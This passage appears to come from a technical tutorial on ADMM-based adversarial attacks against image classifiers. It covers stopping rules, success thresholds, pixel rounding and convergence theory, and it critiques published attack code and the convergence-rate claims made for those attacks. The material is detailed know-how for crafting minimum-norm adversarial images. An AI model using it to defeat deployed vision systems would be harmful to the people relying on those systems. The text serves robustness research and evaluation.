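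Wohlberg's remedy is to use relative residuals. In an attack, this means dividing the length of the primal residual by that of the longer copy, and the length of the dual residual by that of ρs. Both ratios are unitless, which removes the dependence on scaling. But *Adaptive ADMM with Spectral Penalty Parameter Selection* (2016) points out that residual balancing may adapt slowly from a poor starting value, and that convergence is not guaranteed unless ρ eventually stops changing. An attack with ten iterations has time for nine changes, which can alter ρ by a factor of at most 512, too little to get from 0.1 to 2,000.

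### When no perturbation satisfies the constraints

Now suppose neither pixel in the example may change by more than 0.6, and the distance update enforces this limit. Then 2δ₁ + δ₂ can reach at most 1.8, so no allowed perturbation succeeds. With ρ = 1, the attack begins as before, but δ₁ stops at 0.6. The dual variable keeps growing until it pushes the second pixel past the threshold as well. From the eighth iteration, δ stays at (0.6, 0.6) and z at (0.68, 0.64), and every further iteration adds (−0.08, −0.04) to s.

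The copies have stopped at the two closest points of their sets, and s grows without limit because the copies can never be equal. The norm no longer affects δ, which is now the allowed perturbation closest to success.

This behaviour is typical of convex problems. *Douglas–Rachford Splitting and ADMM for Pathological Convex Optimization* (Ryu, Liu and Yin, 2018) studies ADMM through the closely related Douglas–Rachford splitting algorithm. Building on results from the 1970s, it describes how the iterates diverge when a positive distance separates the two constraint sets. The change per iteration settles to a fixed vector, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of iterations. If the sets have no common point but come arbitrarily close to each other, the disagreement can shrink to zero even though no solution exists. This cannot happen in an attack that counts ties as successes,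 because the pixel limits keep all valid images within a bounded region.

The steady change in s can also prove that the problem has no solution. Reversing its sign gives the vector (0.08, 0.04). The dot product of this vector with any allowed perturbation is at most 0.072, but with any perturbation that satisfies the classifier's requirement it is at least 0.08, so no allowed perturbation satisfies the requirement. *OSQP* (2017) describes an ADMM-based solver for quadratic problems that stops if the latest change in its dual variable proves infeasibility in this way, to within a chosen tolerance. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) replaces the tolerance with a test that is exact up to rounding error.

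For a neural network, such a proof covers only the linearised boundary. It shows that no valid image reaches that flat approximation, but the true boundary may curve back into the set of valid images, or the target class may occupy another region. Steady growth in s is therefore a reason to linearise again or restart from another point, but not evidence that the network is robust.

Attacks that use the weighted loss lack even this warning. After an exact classifier update, ρs equals the gradient of the loss, which is at most c times as long as the gradient of the margin, so s cannot grow without limit. With c = 0.8 in the infeasible example, s stops at (−1.6, −0.8) and both copies settle at (0.6, 0), where the margin is still 0.8. Both residuals go to zero, as they would in a successful attack.

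## When to stop: residuals, success thresholds and the best example found

Small residuals alone are therefore a poor reason to stop. They show that the two copies agree and have stopped moving, but the image may still not fool the classifier. Even if it does, a smaller perturbation might also work. An attack needs separate checks for agreement, success and progress.

### Testing whether the copies agree

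Zhao and colleagues give this convergence test for the 2018 attack:

‖δ − z‖₂² ≤ tol and ‖z − z_prev‖₂² ≤ tol,

where z_prev is the classifier copy from the previous iteration and tol is a fixed tolerance.

The error that a given tolerance allows in each pixel value depends on the size of the image. If the disagreement is spread evenly over n pixel values, it can be at most √(tol/n) in each. A handwritten digit has 784 values and an ImageNet image has 268,203, so the same tolerance allows about 18 times less error per value on the larger image. With tol = 0.01, the error can be 0.0036 on the digit, just under one step of an 8-bit image, and 0.0002 on the ImageNet image, a twentieth of a step.

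Relative to the size of the perturbation, this tolerance is looser for ImageNet than for the digits, although it sounds stricter. For random target classes, the ℓ2 attack of Zhao and colleagues reached an average distance of 1.873 on the digits and 0.568 on ImageNet. With tol = 0.01 the copies can be 0.1 apart, which is 5 per cent of the average distance on the digits and 18 per cent on ImageNet.

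The second half of the test also leaves out ρ. In the two-pixel attack with ρ = 100, the copies agree exactly at the third iteration, and z has moved by 0.0045 since the second. That change squared is 0.00002, so the test passes at a tolerance of 0.0001, even though the ℓ1 norm is 1.196 and the minimum is 1.

Boyd and colleagues recommend tolerances that scale with the problem. For an attack, their test is

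‖δ − z‖₂ ≤ √n · tol_abs + tol_rel · max(‖δ‖₂, ‖z‖₂)

ρ‖z − z_prev‖₂ ≤ √n · tol_abs + tol_rel · ρ‖s‖₂

The factor √n makes tol_abs a tolerance per pixel value, and tol_rel is a fraction of the quantities being compared. They suggest setting tol_rel to 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ and choosing tol_abs based on the typical size of the variables.

In an attack, the perturbation is tiny. On an ImageNet image, a tol_abs of 0.001 is a quarter of an 8-bit step, but multiplied by √n it allows a disagreement of 0.52, nearly the length of the average perturbation. A tol_abs of 10⁻⁶ adds only 0.0005 to the tolerance, about as much as a tol_rel of 10⁻³.

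With ρ = 100 in the two-pixel attack, the dual residual at the third iteration is a third of ρ‖s‖₂, so the scaled test correctly fails. With ρ = 1, tol_rel = 10⁻³ and no absolute term, the test passes at the tenth iteration, where δ is (1.0008, 0). But loosening tol_rel to 10⁻² makes it pass at the seventh, where δ is (0.991, 0) and does not fool the classifier.

The case for residual tests comes from a bound on convex problems. The norm of δ exceeds the minimum by at most

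ρ‖s‖₂ · ‖δ − z‖₂ + d · ρ‖z − z_prev‖₂,

where d is the distance from δ to the solution. At the third iteration with ρ = 100, the first term is zero, d is 0.438 and the dual residual is 0.447. The bound is 0.196, which is exactly the excess of 1.196 over 1. An attacker does not know d, though, and the bound fails without convexity. On a neural network, small residuals are useful evidence that the iteration has settled, and no more than that.

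The published experiments report fixed iteration counts instead, from 10 to 100 depending on the norm. *StrAttack*, the code for Xu, Liu and colleagues' grouped attack, also uses fixed counts and never computes a residual. By default, it tries eight values of c, with 1,000 iterations for the first, 2,000 for the second and so on up to 8,000 for the eighth, for a total of 36,000.

### What counts as success

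An attack succeeds when the logit margin is negative. Zhao and colleagues also accept a margin of exactly zero, where the target class ties with its strongest rival. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, the code for the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, finds the highest-scoring class with a NumPy function that returns the first of any equal maxima, so a tie counts as a success only if the target has a lower class number than its rival.

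Exact ties would be rare, except that the attack projects images onto the boundary, where the margin is zero. Rounding error then determines which side an image falls on. It is safer to aim slightly past the boundary and accept only margins strictly below zero.

The confidence parameter κ sets the target margin, because the loss penalizes any margin above −κ. In the two-pixel example, let the margin be 2 − 2δ₁ − δ₂. Raising κ from 0 to 0.1 increases the smallest ℓ1 norm from 1 to 1.05, which is an increase of κ times the Lagrange multiplier of 0.5.

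A positive κ can also make the distance copy, δ, pass the success test. In the single-pixel example, δ approaches 0.4 from below but doesn't reach it in a finite number of iterations, so every test of δ fails. With a margin of 4 − 10δ and κ = 0.1, the copies converge to 0.41 instead, and δ exceeds 0.4 in the ninth iteration.

The success test can use a different margin from the update. If κ is only a safeguard, any margin below zero can count as success. If the user wants an example with confidence κ, the margin must be at most −κ. Carlini's code checks this by subtracting κ from the target's score before finding the highest score. The code also adds κ to the loss, so that zero loss means a margin of −κ or lower. Without that shift, a search for the smallest c that brings the loss to zero would accept a tie for the highest score.

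Much larger values of κ help adversarial examples transfer to other networks. Zhao and colleagues made adversarial digits on one network and tried them on a second, trained with defensive distillation. With κ = 0 the examples did not transfer. Success on the second network peaked at κ = 50. For random and for the hardest target classes, it fell at larger values because examples with such a large margin were hard to find even on the first network. The norm of a perturbation made with such a large κ no longer estimates the minimum needed for misclassification alone.

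### Rounding to 8-bit pixels

An attack computes continuous pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores each value as a multiple of 1/255. Rounding can therefore change each value by up to 0.002. For an image of a handwritten digit, the rounding error has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.055, which is small compared with an average perturbation of 1.873.

On ImageNet, rounding to 8 bits can make the attack fail. The ℓ2 perturbations of Zhao and colleagues had an average ℓ1 norm of 177.6. Spread over 268,203 values, that is 0.00066 per value, or a sixth of an 8-bit step. If the original image was stored in 8 bits, rounding removes every change smaller than half a step. With that average, at most about a third of the values can have changed by more than half a step, so rounding returns at least about two thirds of them to their original values.

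Changes to each pixel can be very small and still survive storage. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. If all 268,203 values change by one step, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.0039, but the ℓ2 norm is 2.03, more than three times the average for the ADMM attack. The objective of an ℓ2 attack that ignores storage does not favor such a perturbation.

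If the adversarial image will be saved as a file, the attack should round its pixel values, run the network on the rounded image and measure the norm again. If the rounded image fails, the attack needs a larger κ. This step is unnecessary if the network accepts fractional pixel values directly.

### Which copy to test

Until the copies δ and z agree, x + δ and x + z are different images, and one may succeed while the other fails. For example, in the two-pixel attack with ρ = 1, z succeeds in every iteration because ties count as successes.

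| Iteration | ‖z‖₁ | ‖δ‖₁ | Does δ succeed? | Best so far, δ only | Best so far, both copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0 | no | – | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.6 | no | – | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.024 | 1.04 | yes | 1.04 | 1.024 |
| 4 | 1.058 | 1.096 | yes | 1.04 | 1.024 |
| 5 | 1.018 | 1.030 | yes | 1.030 | 1.018 |
| 6 | 1.001 | 0.993 | no | 1.030 | 1.001 |
| 7 | 1.002 | 0.991 | no | 1.030 | 1.001 |
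| 8 | 1.0004 | 0.998 | no | 1.030 | 1.0004 |
| 9 | 1.0006 | 1.0009 | yes | 1.0009 | 1.0004 |

An attack that stopped at the first success of either copy would return a norm of 1.2, which is a valid upper bound but 20 per cent too high. Waiting for δ to succeed gives 1.04 at the third iteration. The norm rises to 1.096 at the next iteration, then falls to 1.030. An attack that returns its final iterate can therefore lose a better example it found earlier, and if it stopped at iterations 6 to 8, it would return a δ that fails.

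The classifier copy z looks like the better choice in this table only because the boundary is flat and the projection is exact. With a network, z may fail too, if the inner loop ended early or a linear approximation missed the true boundary. It also tends to be less sparse than δ. At the fifth iteration, for example, δ changes one pixel and z changes both. On a real image, z might change nearly every pixel slightly, which would make its ℓ0 count meaningless, so an ℓ0 attack has to test δ.

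For the same reason, Xu and colleagues test the group copy, in which whole groups of pixels are set exactly to zero, and store the successful version with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Their code doesn't clip this copy, so a stored image may contain pixel values outside the valid range until the group copy agrees with the clipped copy. Any copy that does not obey the pixel limits needs clipping before the test, and its norm has to be measured after clipping.

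Testing z during an inner Adam loop needs no extra computation, because each step already computes the logits, so every image along the way can be a candidate. Testing δ takes an extra forward pass, which is negligible after a thousand inner steps. In linearised ADMM, where an iteration otherwise needs one forward and one backward pass, it raises the total from two passes to three. The StrAttack code does unnecessary work here by computing a full gradient at the group copy and then discarding it.

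The attack can also improve a successful perturbation by scaling it down. If x + δ succeeds, the attack can try half of δ, then a quarter if that succeeds or three quarters if it fails, and so on. Each trial takes one forward pass. At the third iteration, this would shrink (1.04, 0) to (1, 0). It would not shorten the first z, (0.8, 0.4), which already lies on the boundary. Only further ADMM iterations can improve that perturbation, by changing its direction.

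### A complete stopping rule

The rule below tests both copies and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found so far. It stops when progress in reducing that perturbation's norm has stalled over the last W iterations, or when the budget runs out.

```
δ, z, s ← 0
best ← none;  size[0] ← ∞;  crossed ← no

for k = 1, 2, 3, … while the budget of network passes lasts:
    δ ← distance update from z − s
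    z ← classifier update from δ + s, aiming for a margin of −κ
    s ← s + δ − z

    size[k] ← size[k−1]
    for p in (δ, z):                      # for ℓ0, test δ only
        x′ ← x + p, clipped to [0, 1]
        if the image will be saved: round x′ to 8 bits
        if M_t(x′) < 0:
            if p is δ: crossed ← yes
            if ‖x′ − x‖ < size[k]:
                best ← x′;  size[k] ← ‖x′ − x‖

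    if crossed and k > W and size[k] > 0.999 · size[k−W]:
        stop

return best and its norm, or "no example found"
```

The rule compares the record with its value W iterations earlier because progress can be slow or irregular. With ρ = 100, the norm in the two-pixel attack falls by only 0.002 per iteration, so a rule that required a 1 per cent fall each time would stop near 1.196. Over five iterations the norm falls by about 0.8 per cent, well above the 0.1 per cent that the rule requires. A window that is too short can also stop the attack too early. If the attack tested only δ and allowed three iterations without progress, it would stop at the eighth iteration with a norm of 1.030, just before the ninth gave 1.0009.

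The "crossed" flag prevents the rule from stopping before the search has properly begun. With ρ = 0.1, δ stays at zero and z at (0.8, 0.4) for 12 iterations, so the record looks stalled. The rule waits until δ first succeeds, at the 15th iteration, and by then z has reached a norm of 1.008. With ρ = 1, W = 5 and ties counted as successes, the rule stops after 13 iterations, within 0.01 per cent of the minimum.

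The stopping condition does not use the residuals, because on a network the copies may keep oscillating after the best example has stopped improving, and that example is still valid. Both residuals are still worth logging. If the best example has stopped improving while the primal residual (the disagreement between the copies) is large, this suggests that ρ is badly chosen. A large dual residual shows that the copies are still changing between iterations.

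An attack that searches over c runs this loop once for each value of c and needs two records. Carlini's code keeps the best success for the current c, which it uses to choose whether to raise or lower c next, and the best success over the whole search, which it returns. Xu and colleagues' code partly merges the two records, so if a value of c gives a success that does not beat the overall best, the code raises c as though the attack had failed.

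A run that uses up its budget without success should count as a failure rather than be left out of the average. In the 2018 ImageNet experiments with random targets, a one-step gradient attack succeeded in only 1.5 per cent of cases, while ADMM succeeded in all of them. The one-step attack had an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.0005, compared with 0.0059 for ADMM, but its average covered only the cases where it succeeded.

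*AttackBench* wraps the network in code that monitors every query, halts the attack once the budget is used up, and returns the best adversarial example found at any point. This corrects for the many implementations that return only their last image. However, the wrapper can record only images that the network receives. The 2018 ADMM attack passes only x + z through the network, so the wrapper would not record a successful x + δ unless the attack tested it.

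### Early-abort rules in published code

Most attack code uses the loss to decide when to stop an unpromising search. Carlini's ℓ2 code has such a rule, and later libraries adapted it, including Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, adversarial-attacks-pytorch and MindArmour (MindSpore, *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*).

| Code | Stops when | Checks every | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
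| Carlini, ℓ2 | the loss has not fallen by 0.01 per cent | tenth of the run | smallest success |
| Perceptron Robustness Benchmark | the loss has not fallen by 0.01 per cent | tenth of the run | smallest success |
| adversarial-attacks-pytorch | the loss has risen | tenth of the run | smallest success |
| MindSpore | the loss has stopped falling | twentieth of the run | first success, by default |
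| Xu and colleagues | never | – | smallest success |

Default settings also affect when an attack stops. One copy of Carlini's code, distributed with an elastic-net attack, turns the stopping rule off by default and allows 10,000 steps, while the copy distributed with StrAttack turns it on and allows 1,000. StrAttack's own ADMM class accepts and stores the same switch, but its loop never uses it. MindArmour has one switch for stopping when the loss stalls and another, called "fast", for returning the first adversarial example found. Both are on by default, so a user who wants a minimum-norm estimate has to turn "fast" off.

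Carlini's rule adds up the loss over a batch of images, so it can stop the search for an image that is still improving if the others get worse. It also compares the first loss with a fixed value of one million. In the copy that starts at c = 0.001, eight failures in a row raise c to 100,000. A total margin of about 10 across the batch is then enough to reach that value and end the search at its first step.

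A stopping rule based on the current loss suits an inner Adam loop, where δ and s are fixed and the steps are meant to lower a single function. Zhao and colleagues run a fixed number of inner steps, and could probably skip many of them with such a rule. The rule works poorly for the outer ADMM loop. In the two-pixel attack, the norm of δ rises in the second, third and fourth iterations, the last time after δ has already succeeded. Stopping when the norm rises would leave the answer at 1.04 or worse. The smallest norm among the successful examples found so far can never increase, so it is a better quantity to monitor.

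### When the first success is enough

A fixed-budget attack looks for any perturbation within the budget that fools the network, so it can stop at the first success. Deciding when to abandon a failing run is harder. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, 2025) proposes stopping when the search enters a cycle, because it will then find nothing new. This method gives exactly the same estimate of robustness as the full run in much less time.

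The same idea could detect an ADMM attack that oscillates, like the linearised one whose z alternated between 0.7 and −0.3. Both z and s would have to return to earlier values, because the next iteration depends on both. The parameters would also have to stay constant, so the test wouldn't work with a growing η_k.

A minimum-norm attack can also stop early if the user only needs an adversarial example within a particular distance. Suppose the user wants to refute a claim that no perturbation with an ℓ1 norm below 1.1 fools the two-pixel classifier. The z from the first iteration is too large, with a norm of 1.2, but the attack can stop after the second, when the norm of z is 1.08.

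Sometimes the first success is only one step of a longer search. Carlini (2016), in *l0_attack.py*, looks for a perturbation that changes few pixels by running an ℓ2 search repeatedly. Each search stops at its first valid solution, with the target ahead by about 0.01, because the goal is to change fewer pixels and reducing the ℓ2 norm further in every round would be wasted effort. After each success, an outer loop picks some of the pixels that contribute least, measured by the size of the change times the gradient, restores their original values and keeps them fixed. The loop ends when a search fails and returns the last valid solution.

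DeepFool stops at its first success because each step moves towards the nearest point of a linearised boundary, so the first crossing tends to be close. Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran it with a limit of 100 iterations and let it stop earlier at an intermediate solution. ADMM's first adversarial example may not be close. In the query-only attack of Zhao and colleagues, which starts from the unchanged image, the ℓ2 distance rises until the first adversarial example appears, then begins to fall.

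## What convergence theory does and does not guarantee

An attack that keeps its best adversarial example can stop at any time and still return a valid upper bound on the minimum norm. Convergence theory is about whether ADMM would reach that minimum if it kept running, and how quickly. The guarantees are good for convex problems, but for attacks on neural networks the theorems either do not apply or guarantee something weaker than reaching a minimum.

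### When the successful perturbations form a convex set

Suppose that the norm is convex and that the successful perturbations form a closed convex set, as in the two-pixel example with its straight boundary. If at least one perturbation succeeds, ADMM converges for every ρ > 0 and from any starting point. The difference between the two copies goes to zero, and the norm of δ approaches the minimum. The norm need not be differentiable everywhere, so this result covers ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

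He and Yuan proved in 2012 that the error after k iterations is at most a constant divided by k, so ten times the accuracy may take ten times as many iterations. Their bound applies to the average of the iterates. An average of successful perturbations is guaranteed to succeed only if the set of successful perturbations is convex, which it may not be for a neural network.

Deng and Yin (2016) proved a faster, linear rate under stronger conditions, meaning that each iteration multiplies the error by at most some fixed factor below 1. In the simplest case, one of the two functions must be strongly convex and have a Lipschitz gradient, one that changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved. The squared ℓ2 norm meets both conditions, with L = 2 because its gradient is 2δ, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms meet neither.

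ADMM can converge linearly without these conditions. In the two-pixel ℓ1 attack with ρ = 1, the first entry of δ differs from its final value by 0.04, 0.096, 0.030 and −0.007 in iterations 3 to 6. Each error is 0.4 times the previous one minus 0.2 times the one before that, so the errors are multiplied on average by √0.2, or about 0.45, per iteration. This rate does not depend on ρ, because √0.2 is the cosine of the angle between the boundary and the axis of the first pixel. The penalty parameter affects only how long the attack takes to settle on which pixel to change.

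### The rate for squared ℓ2 at a flat boundary

For squared ℓ2 and one linear constraint, a short calculation gives the exact rate. Let u = δ + s again be the point that the classifier update projects onto the boundary. After the projection, the dual update leaves s = u − z. The next distance update gives δ = ρ(z − s)/(2 + ρ) = ρ(2z − u)/(2 + ρ), and adding s gives the next starting point:

u ← ((ρ − 2)z + 2u)/(ρ + 2).

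The vector u has a part along the normal (the direction at right angles to the boundary) and a part parallel to the boundary. While the constraint is active, the projection always puts z on the boundary, so the normal part of z is constant and the formula multiplies the error in the normal part of u by 2/(2 + ρ). The projection doesn't change the parallel part, so z and u agree there, and the formula multiplies that part by ρ/(2 + ρ). The shortest perturbation has no parallel part, so any parallel part of u is unnecessary.

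| ρ | Normal error kept per iteration | Parallel part kept per iteration | Normal error left after ten | Parallel part left after ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% | 1.7% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 9% | 91% | almost none | 39% |
| 100 | 2% | 98% | almost none | 82% |

Raising ρ speeds up one part and slows down the other. The best compromise is ρ = 2, where both halve in every iteration.

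The 39 per cent in the table corresponds to the ℓ2 settings of Zhao and colleagues, ρ = 20 and ten iterations. It is a model calculation, not a measurement of their attack, which works with curved boundaries and uses Adam instead of an exact projection. The remaining parallel part also adds less than its own length to the norm, because it is at right angles to the normal part. If the normal part is 0.5 long and the parallel part is initially 0.3, the perturbation's length falls from 0.583 to 0.513 after ten iterations, which is 2.6 per cent above the minimum.

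Using ρ = 2 also has a practical drawback, because the formula becomes u ← u/2. As a result, u returns to the original image, and each classifier update becomes the original minimum-norm problem again. For larger ρ, u settles at a fraction 1 − 2/ρ of the way to the boundary. With ρ = 20 that is 90 per cent, which is close enough to make a linear approximation at the boundary more reliable.

### What the theorems say without convexity

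The usual proof for convex problems shows that the iterates get closer to a solution, but this argument fails for non-convex problems. Hong, Luo and Razaviyayn (2014), in *Convergence Analysis of Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, instead track the value of the augmented Lagrangian. Their setting covers the attack's order of updates, with a convex norm and the pixel limits applied to the copy of the variable used in the distance term.

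The distance and classifier updates lower the augmented Lagrangian, and the dual update raises it. The proof has to show that the fall is larger than the rise:

- The dual update raises the value by ‖λ − λ_prev‖₂²/ρ, where λ = ρs holds the unscaled multipliers and λ_prev their previous values.
- After an exact classifier update, λ equals the gradient of the loss at z. If that gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, λ changes by at most L times the change in z, so the rise is at most (L²/ρ)‖z − z_prev‖₂².
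- The classifier update lowers the value by at least (γ/2)‖z − z_prev‖₂², where γ measures how strongly convex the classifier subproblem is.

The value therefore falls overall if ργ > 2L². Since γ is at least ρ − L, any ρ above 2L is enough.

Under these conditions, the differences between the copies shrink to zero, and every limit point of the iterates is stationary, meaning no small change improves the objective to first order. Bringing a squared measure of the remaining error below ε takes at most on the order of 1/ε iterations.

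Wang, Yin and Zeng (2015), in *Global Convergence of ADMM in Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*, allow almost any function in the first block, including the ℓ0 count. The function updated last must still have a Lipschitz gradient. To show that this condition matters, they give the problem

minimise −|δ| + |z| subject to δ = z and −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1.

Every allowed point has the value 0, so all of them are solutions. But δ jumps between 2/ρ and −2/ρ forever from some starting points, while z stays at 0. A larger ρ makes the jumps shorter but does not stop them.

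### Checking the conditions against the attacks

The table compares the conditions with three kinds of attack.

| Condition | Zhao and colleagues, squared ℓ2 | Zhao and colleagues, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function updated last has a Lipschitz gradient | yes, after swapping the order | no | no |
| ρ is large enough | yes | no finite ρ is | no |
| The classifier update is exact | no | no | not required |
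| The objective stays the same | no | yes | yes, for each value of c |
| Some z can match any values of the other copies | yes | yes | no |

**Lipschitz gradients.** The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their gradients jump wherever two pieces meet. Taking the maximum over rival classes adds more jumps, and the cut-off at −κ adds another. With κ = 0, this last jump lies on the boundary where the attack should end. A gradient with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant L, so no finite ρ can satisfy the condition ρ > 2L.

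Rounding off the kink makes L finite but large. In the single-pixel example with c = 0.08, the slope of the loss jumps by 0.8 at the boundary. Spreading that jump over a pixel change of 0.01 gives L = 80, so the general condition requires ρ > 160. For squared ℓ2 and a flat boundary, ρ = 160 would remove only 1.2 per cent of the parallel part per iteration.

The squared ℓ2 attack could avoid this problem by updating z first and δ last. The function in the last block would then be ‖δ‖₂², which is smooth, so the loss could have any number of kinks. The order makes no real difference for this attack, because both orders lead to the same formula for u. Repeating the calculation of rises and falls with L = 2 and γ = ρ + 2 gives the condition ρ > 2, and the general bound of Wang and colleagues is 10. The published setting of ρ = 20 satisfies both.

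This theorem assumes that every classifier update finds a global minimum. If misclassification is a hard constraint, each update is itself a minimum-norm ℓ2 problem. When δ and s start at zero, the first update is the original problem, so an attacker who could solve it exactly would not need a second iteration.

Wang and colleagues also allow inexact updates if the errors have a finite sum over all iterations. Errors that shrink like 1/k² meet this condition, while errors that shrink like 1/k do not. A fixed number of Adam steps does not guarantee that the errors shrink at all.

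*Analysis of the alternating direction method of multipliers for nonconvex problems* (Harwood, 2019) requires only local solutions of the subproblems, but it guarantees convergence only near a solution. The functions must be smooth near that solution, ρ must be large enough, and the iterates must come close enough to the solution. For each subproblem, the solver must also return the local minimum nearest to that solution.

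A curved boundary shows why ρ matters even close to the answer. Let d be the distance from the original image to the boundary, and suppose that the boundary is a circle of radius 2d, with the successful perturbations outside it. The circle's centre lies at distance d from the original image, on the side away from the nearest boundary point. Projecting outwards onto the circle magnifies a small sideways error by ρ/(ρ − 1), so one iteration multiplies that error by

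(ρ² − 2)/((ρ − 1)(ρ + 2)).

At ρ = 20 this factor is 0.95, so ten iterations leave 61 per cent of the error, compared with a factor of 0.91 and 39 per cent for a flat boundary. At ρ = 1.1 the factor is −2.5, so ADMM moves away from the correct answer even if it starts very close to it. With a flat boundary, ADMM converges for any positive ρ.

The convergence theory assumes a fixed objective, but the ℓ2 attack searches for a new loss weight c in every ADMM iteration. Each new c changes the augmented Lagrangian, so a decrease in one iteration may not carry over to the next. If the search solved every subproblem exactly, the result would be the same as with a hard constraint that the attack succeed, but Adam does not guarantee this. Raising c raises L in proportion, so if the last block has a smooth loss, a ρ that is large enough for one value of c may be too small for the next.

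Xu and colleagues write that a proof for non-convex linearised ADMM gives their grouped attack theoretical validity. *Linearized ADMM for Non-convex Non-smooth Optimization with Convergence Analysis* (Liu, Shen and Gu, 2017) proves that the disagreement between the copies vanishes and that any limit points satisfy the first-order conditions for a solution. But the attack does not meet the proof's assumptions.

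First, the loss must have a Lipschitz gradient. Second, the weight η of the extra quadratic term must be constant, and with three copies tied to z, ρ must be at least η². Xu and colleagues set ρ = 1 and η = 5√k at iteration k. If the bound were applied separately at each iteration, ρ would have to be at least 25 in the first iteration and 2,500 in the hundredth.

The theory also assumes that, for any values of the copies in the first block, some z satisfies all the constraints. With a single distance copy, z = δ does so. The grouped attack breaks this assumption whatever the network looks like, because z must equal the distance copy, the clipped copy and the group copy, which is impossible unless all three are equal. This is harmless when every function is convex, but Wang and colleagues cite a non-convex problem where it causes trouble. One copy must lie on a line, another must be one of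 three points, and both must equal a third copy. Only one of the three points is on the line, and ADMM can fail to find it.

More recent theory does not fill the gap. Mei and colleagues (2026) study weakly convex functions, which become convex when a large enough quadratic term is added. An attack's loss is generally not weakly convex, because a ReLU network has concave kinks.

### Stationary points and the minimum norm

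Even an attack that met every condition would be guaranteed only to approach stationary points. For example, suppose a pixel has value 0.5 and the classifier gives the target class if the pixel rises by at least 0.4 or falls by at least 0.3, so the minimum norm is 0.3. Suppose also that an inner gradient search has already taken z to 0.4.

With ρ = 20, u settles at 0.36. The nearest successful perturbation to u is 0.4, so the attack stays at 0.4, where the norm is one third larger than the minimum. With ρ = 2, u moves back towards 0, and an exact projection finds the better solution at −0.3. The worse solution is a fixed point for every ρ above 2.29.

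So a ρ large enough for the convergence theorems can also keep ADMM at the wrong solution. This outcome still satisfies the theorems, since 0.4 is a local minimum. With the weighted loss, a stationary point may not even fool the classifier, as in the infeasible two-pixel attack where both copies settled at (0.6, 0).

### The rates claimed for the attacks

In *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao and colleagues claim a "faster linear convergence rate" than earlier iterative attacks. In their companion paper, *Reinforced Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using ADMM*, they call it a "faster second-order convergence rate". Both papers describe the same ℓ2 algorithm with the same settings. Neither derives or measures a convergence rate, and the results they report are success rates and final distances.

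A second-order rate normally means that the error after each iteration is proportional to the square of the previous error, as in Newton's method close to a solution. An error of 0.1 might become 0.01 and then 0.0001. ADMM does not converge this fast even at a flat boundary with exact updates, the easiest case for the ℓ2 attack. In each iteration, the error perpendicular to the boundary falls by a constant factor, 11 at ρ = 20, and the error parallel to it falls by a factor of only 1.1. "Second-order" could instead refer to an error proportional to 1/k² after k iterations, which Hong and colleagues mention for accelerated versions of ADMM on convex problems, but the attack uses no acceleration.

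The claim of a linear rate is correct for this flat-boundary model, but none of the non-convex theorems above establishes it for a neural network. A linear rate per ADMM iteration also does not make an attack fast, because each iteration of the ℓ2 attack computes 9,000 gradients. The comparison with earlier attacks is also unclear. One of them, the iterative fast gradient method, takes a fixed number of steps that raise the classification loss and does not minimise the norm, so it has no rate of convergence to the minimum norm to compare with ADMM's.

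In the flat-boundary model, stopping ADMM after ten iterations can leave an unnecessary part parallel to the boundary. This error comes from the splitting and the early stop, so it would remain even if every subproblem were solved exactly. The statement in both papers that ADMM adds no sub-optimality beyond that of ordinary gradient-based methods is therefore not true in general.

### Verification as a convex problem

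The convex guarantees hold when ADMM solves a convex relaxation of the problem. *DeepSplit* (Chen, Wong, Kolter and Fazlyab, 2021) does this to prove that a network has no adversarial example within a given region around an image.

The relaxation replaces each ReLU with a convex set of possible outputs. For example, suppose we have already calculated that a unit's input p lies between −1 and 1. The true output is max(p, 0), but the relaxation allows any output from max(p, 0) to (p + 1)/2. At p = 0, the true output is 0, and the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.5. The relaxed network therefore allows every output that the real network can produce, as well as some that it can't.

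DeepSplit gives the layers separate copies of their variables and uses ADMM to make the copies agree. Many of the subproblems can be solved with exact formulas. The relaxed problem is convex, so ADMM converges to its optimum. If the smallest margin over the target class is positive in the relaxed network, no perturbation in the region can make the real network choose that class.

The convergence guarantee covers only the relaxed problem, whose optimal value is a lower bound on the minimum norm. The relaxed solution may include combinations of outputs that the real network can never produce. If the relaxed margin is negative, an adversarial example may or may not exist, and the relaxed solution may not provide one.

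## Perturbations confined to groups of pixels

ADMM suits an attack whose objective has several terms that are simple to update separately but not together. That is a better reason to prefer ADMM than convergence theory, which offers little support for the choice. StrAttack, by Xu and colleagues, has such an objective. It looks for a small perturbation confined to a few regions of the image, whereas the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly and an ℓ0 attack changes a few scattered pixels by a lot.

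### Groups and their penalty

A square mask of r by r pixels, covering all colour channels, slides across the image S pixels at a time, and each position defines one group. An image of width W and height H has

((W − r)/S + 1) · ((H − r)/S + 1)

groups. If S = r, the groups tile the image without overlapping. If S is smaller than r, neighbouring groups share pixels. For ImageNet, Xu and colleagues use r = S = 13, which gives 23 × 23 = 529 groups of 507 values each. For handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the groups are 2 by 2 pixels.

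Write y[i] for the part of the group copy y inside group i. The group penalty is

G(y) = τ Σᵢ ‖y[i]‖₂,

where τ sets its weight. It matters that the lengths are not squared. The sum of the squared lengths is the squared ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation, which does not depend on how the pixels are grouped. Without the squares, a perturbation of length 1 inside a single group costs τ. The same length spread evenly over four groups gives each a length of 0.5 and costs 2τ.

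StrAttack adds this penalty to the squared ℓ2 norm and the classification loss, using the copies described earlier.

### Shrinking or removing a block

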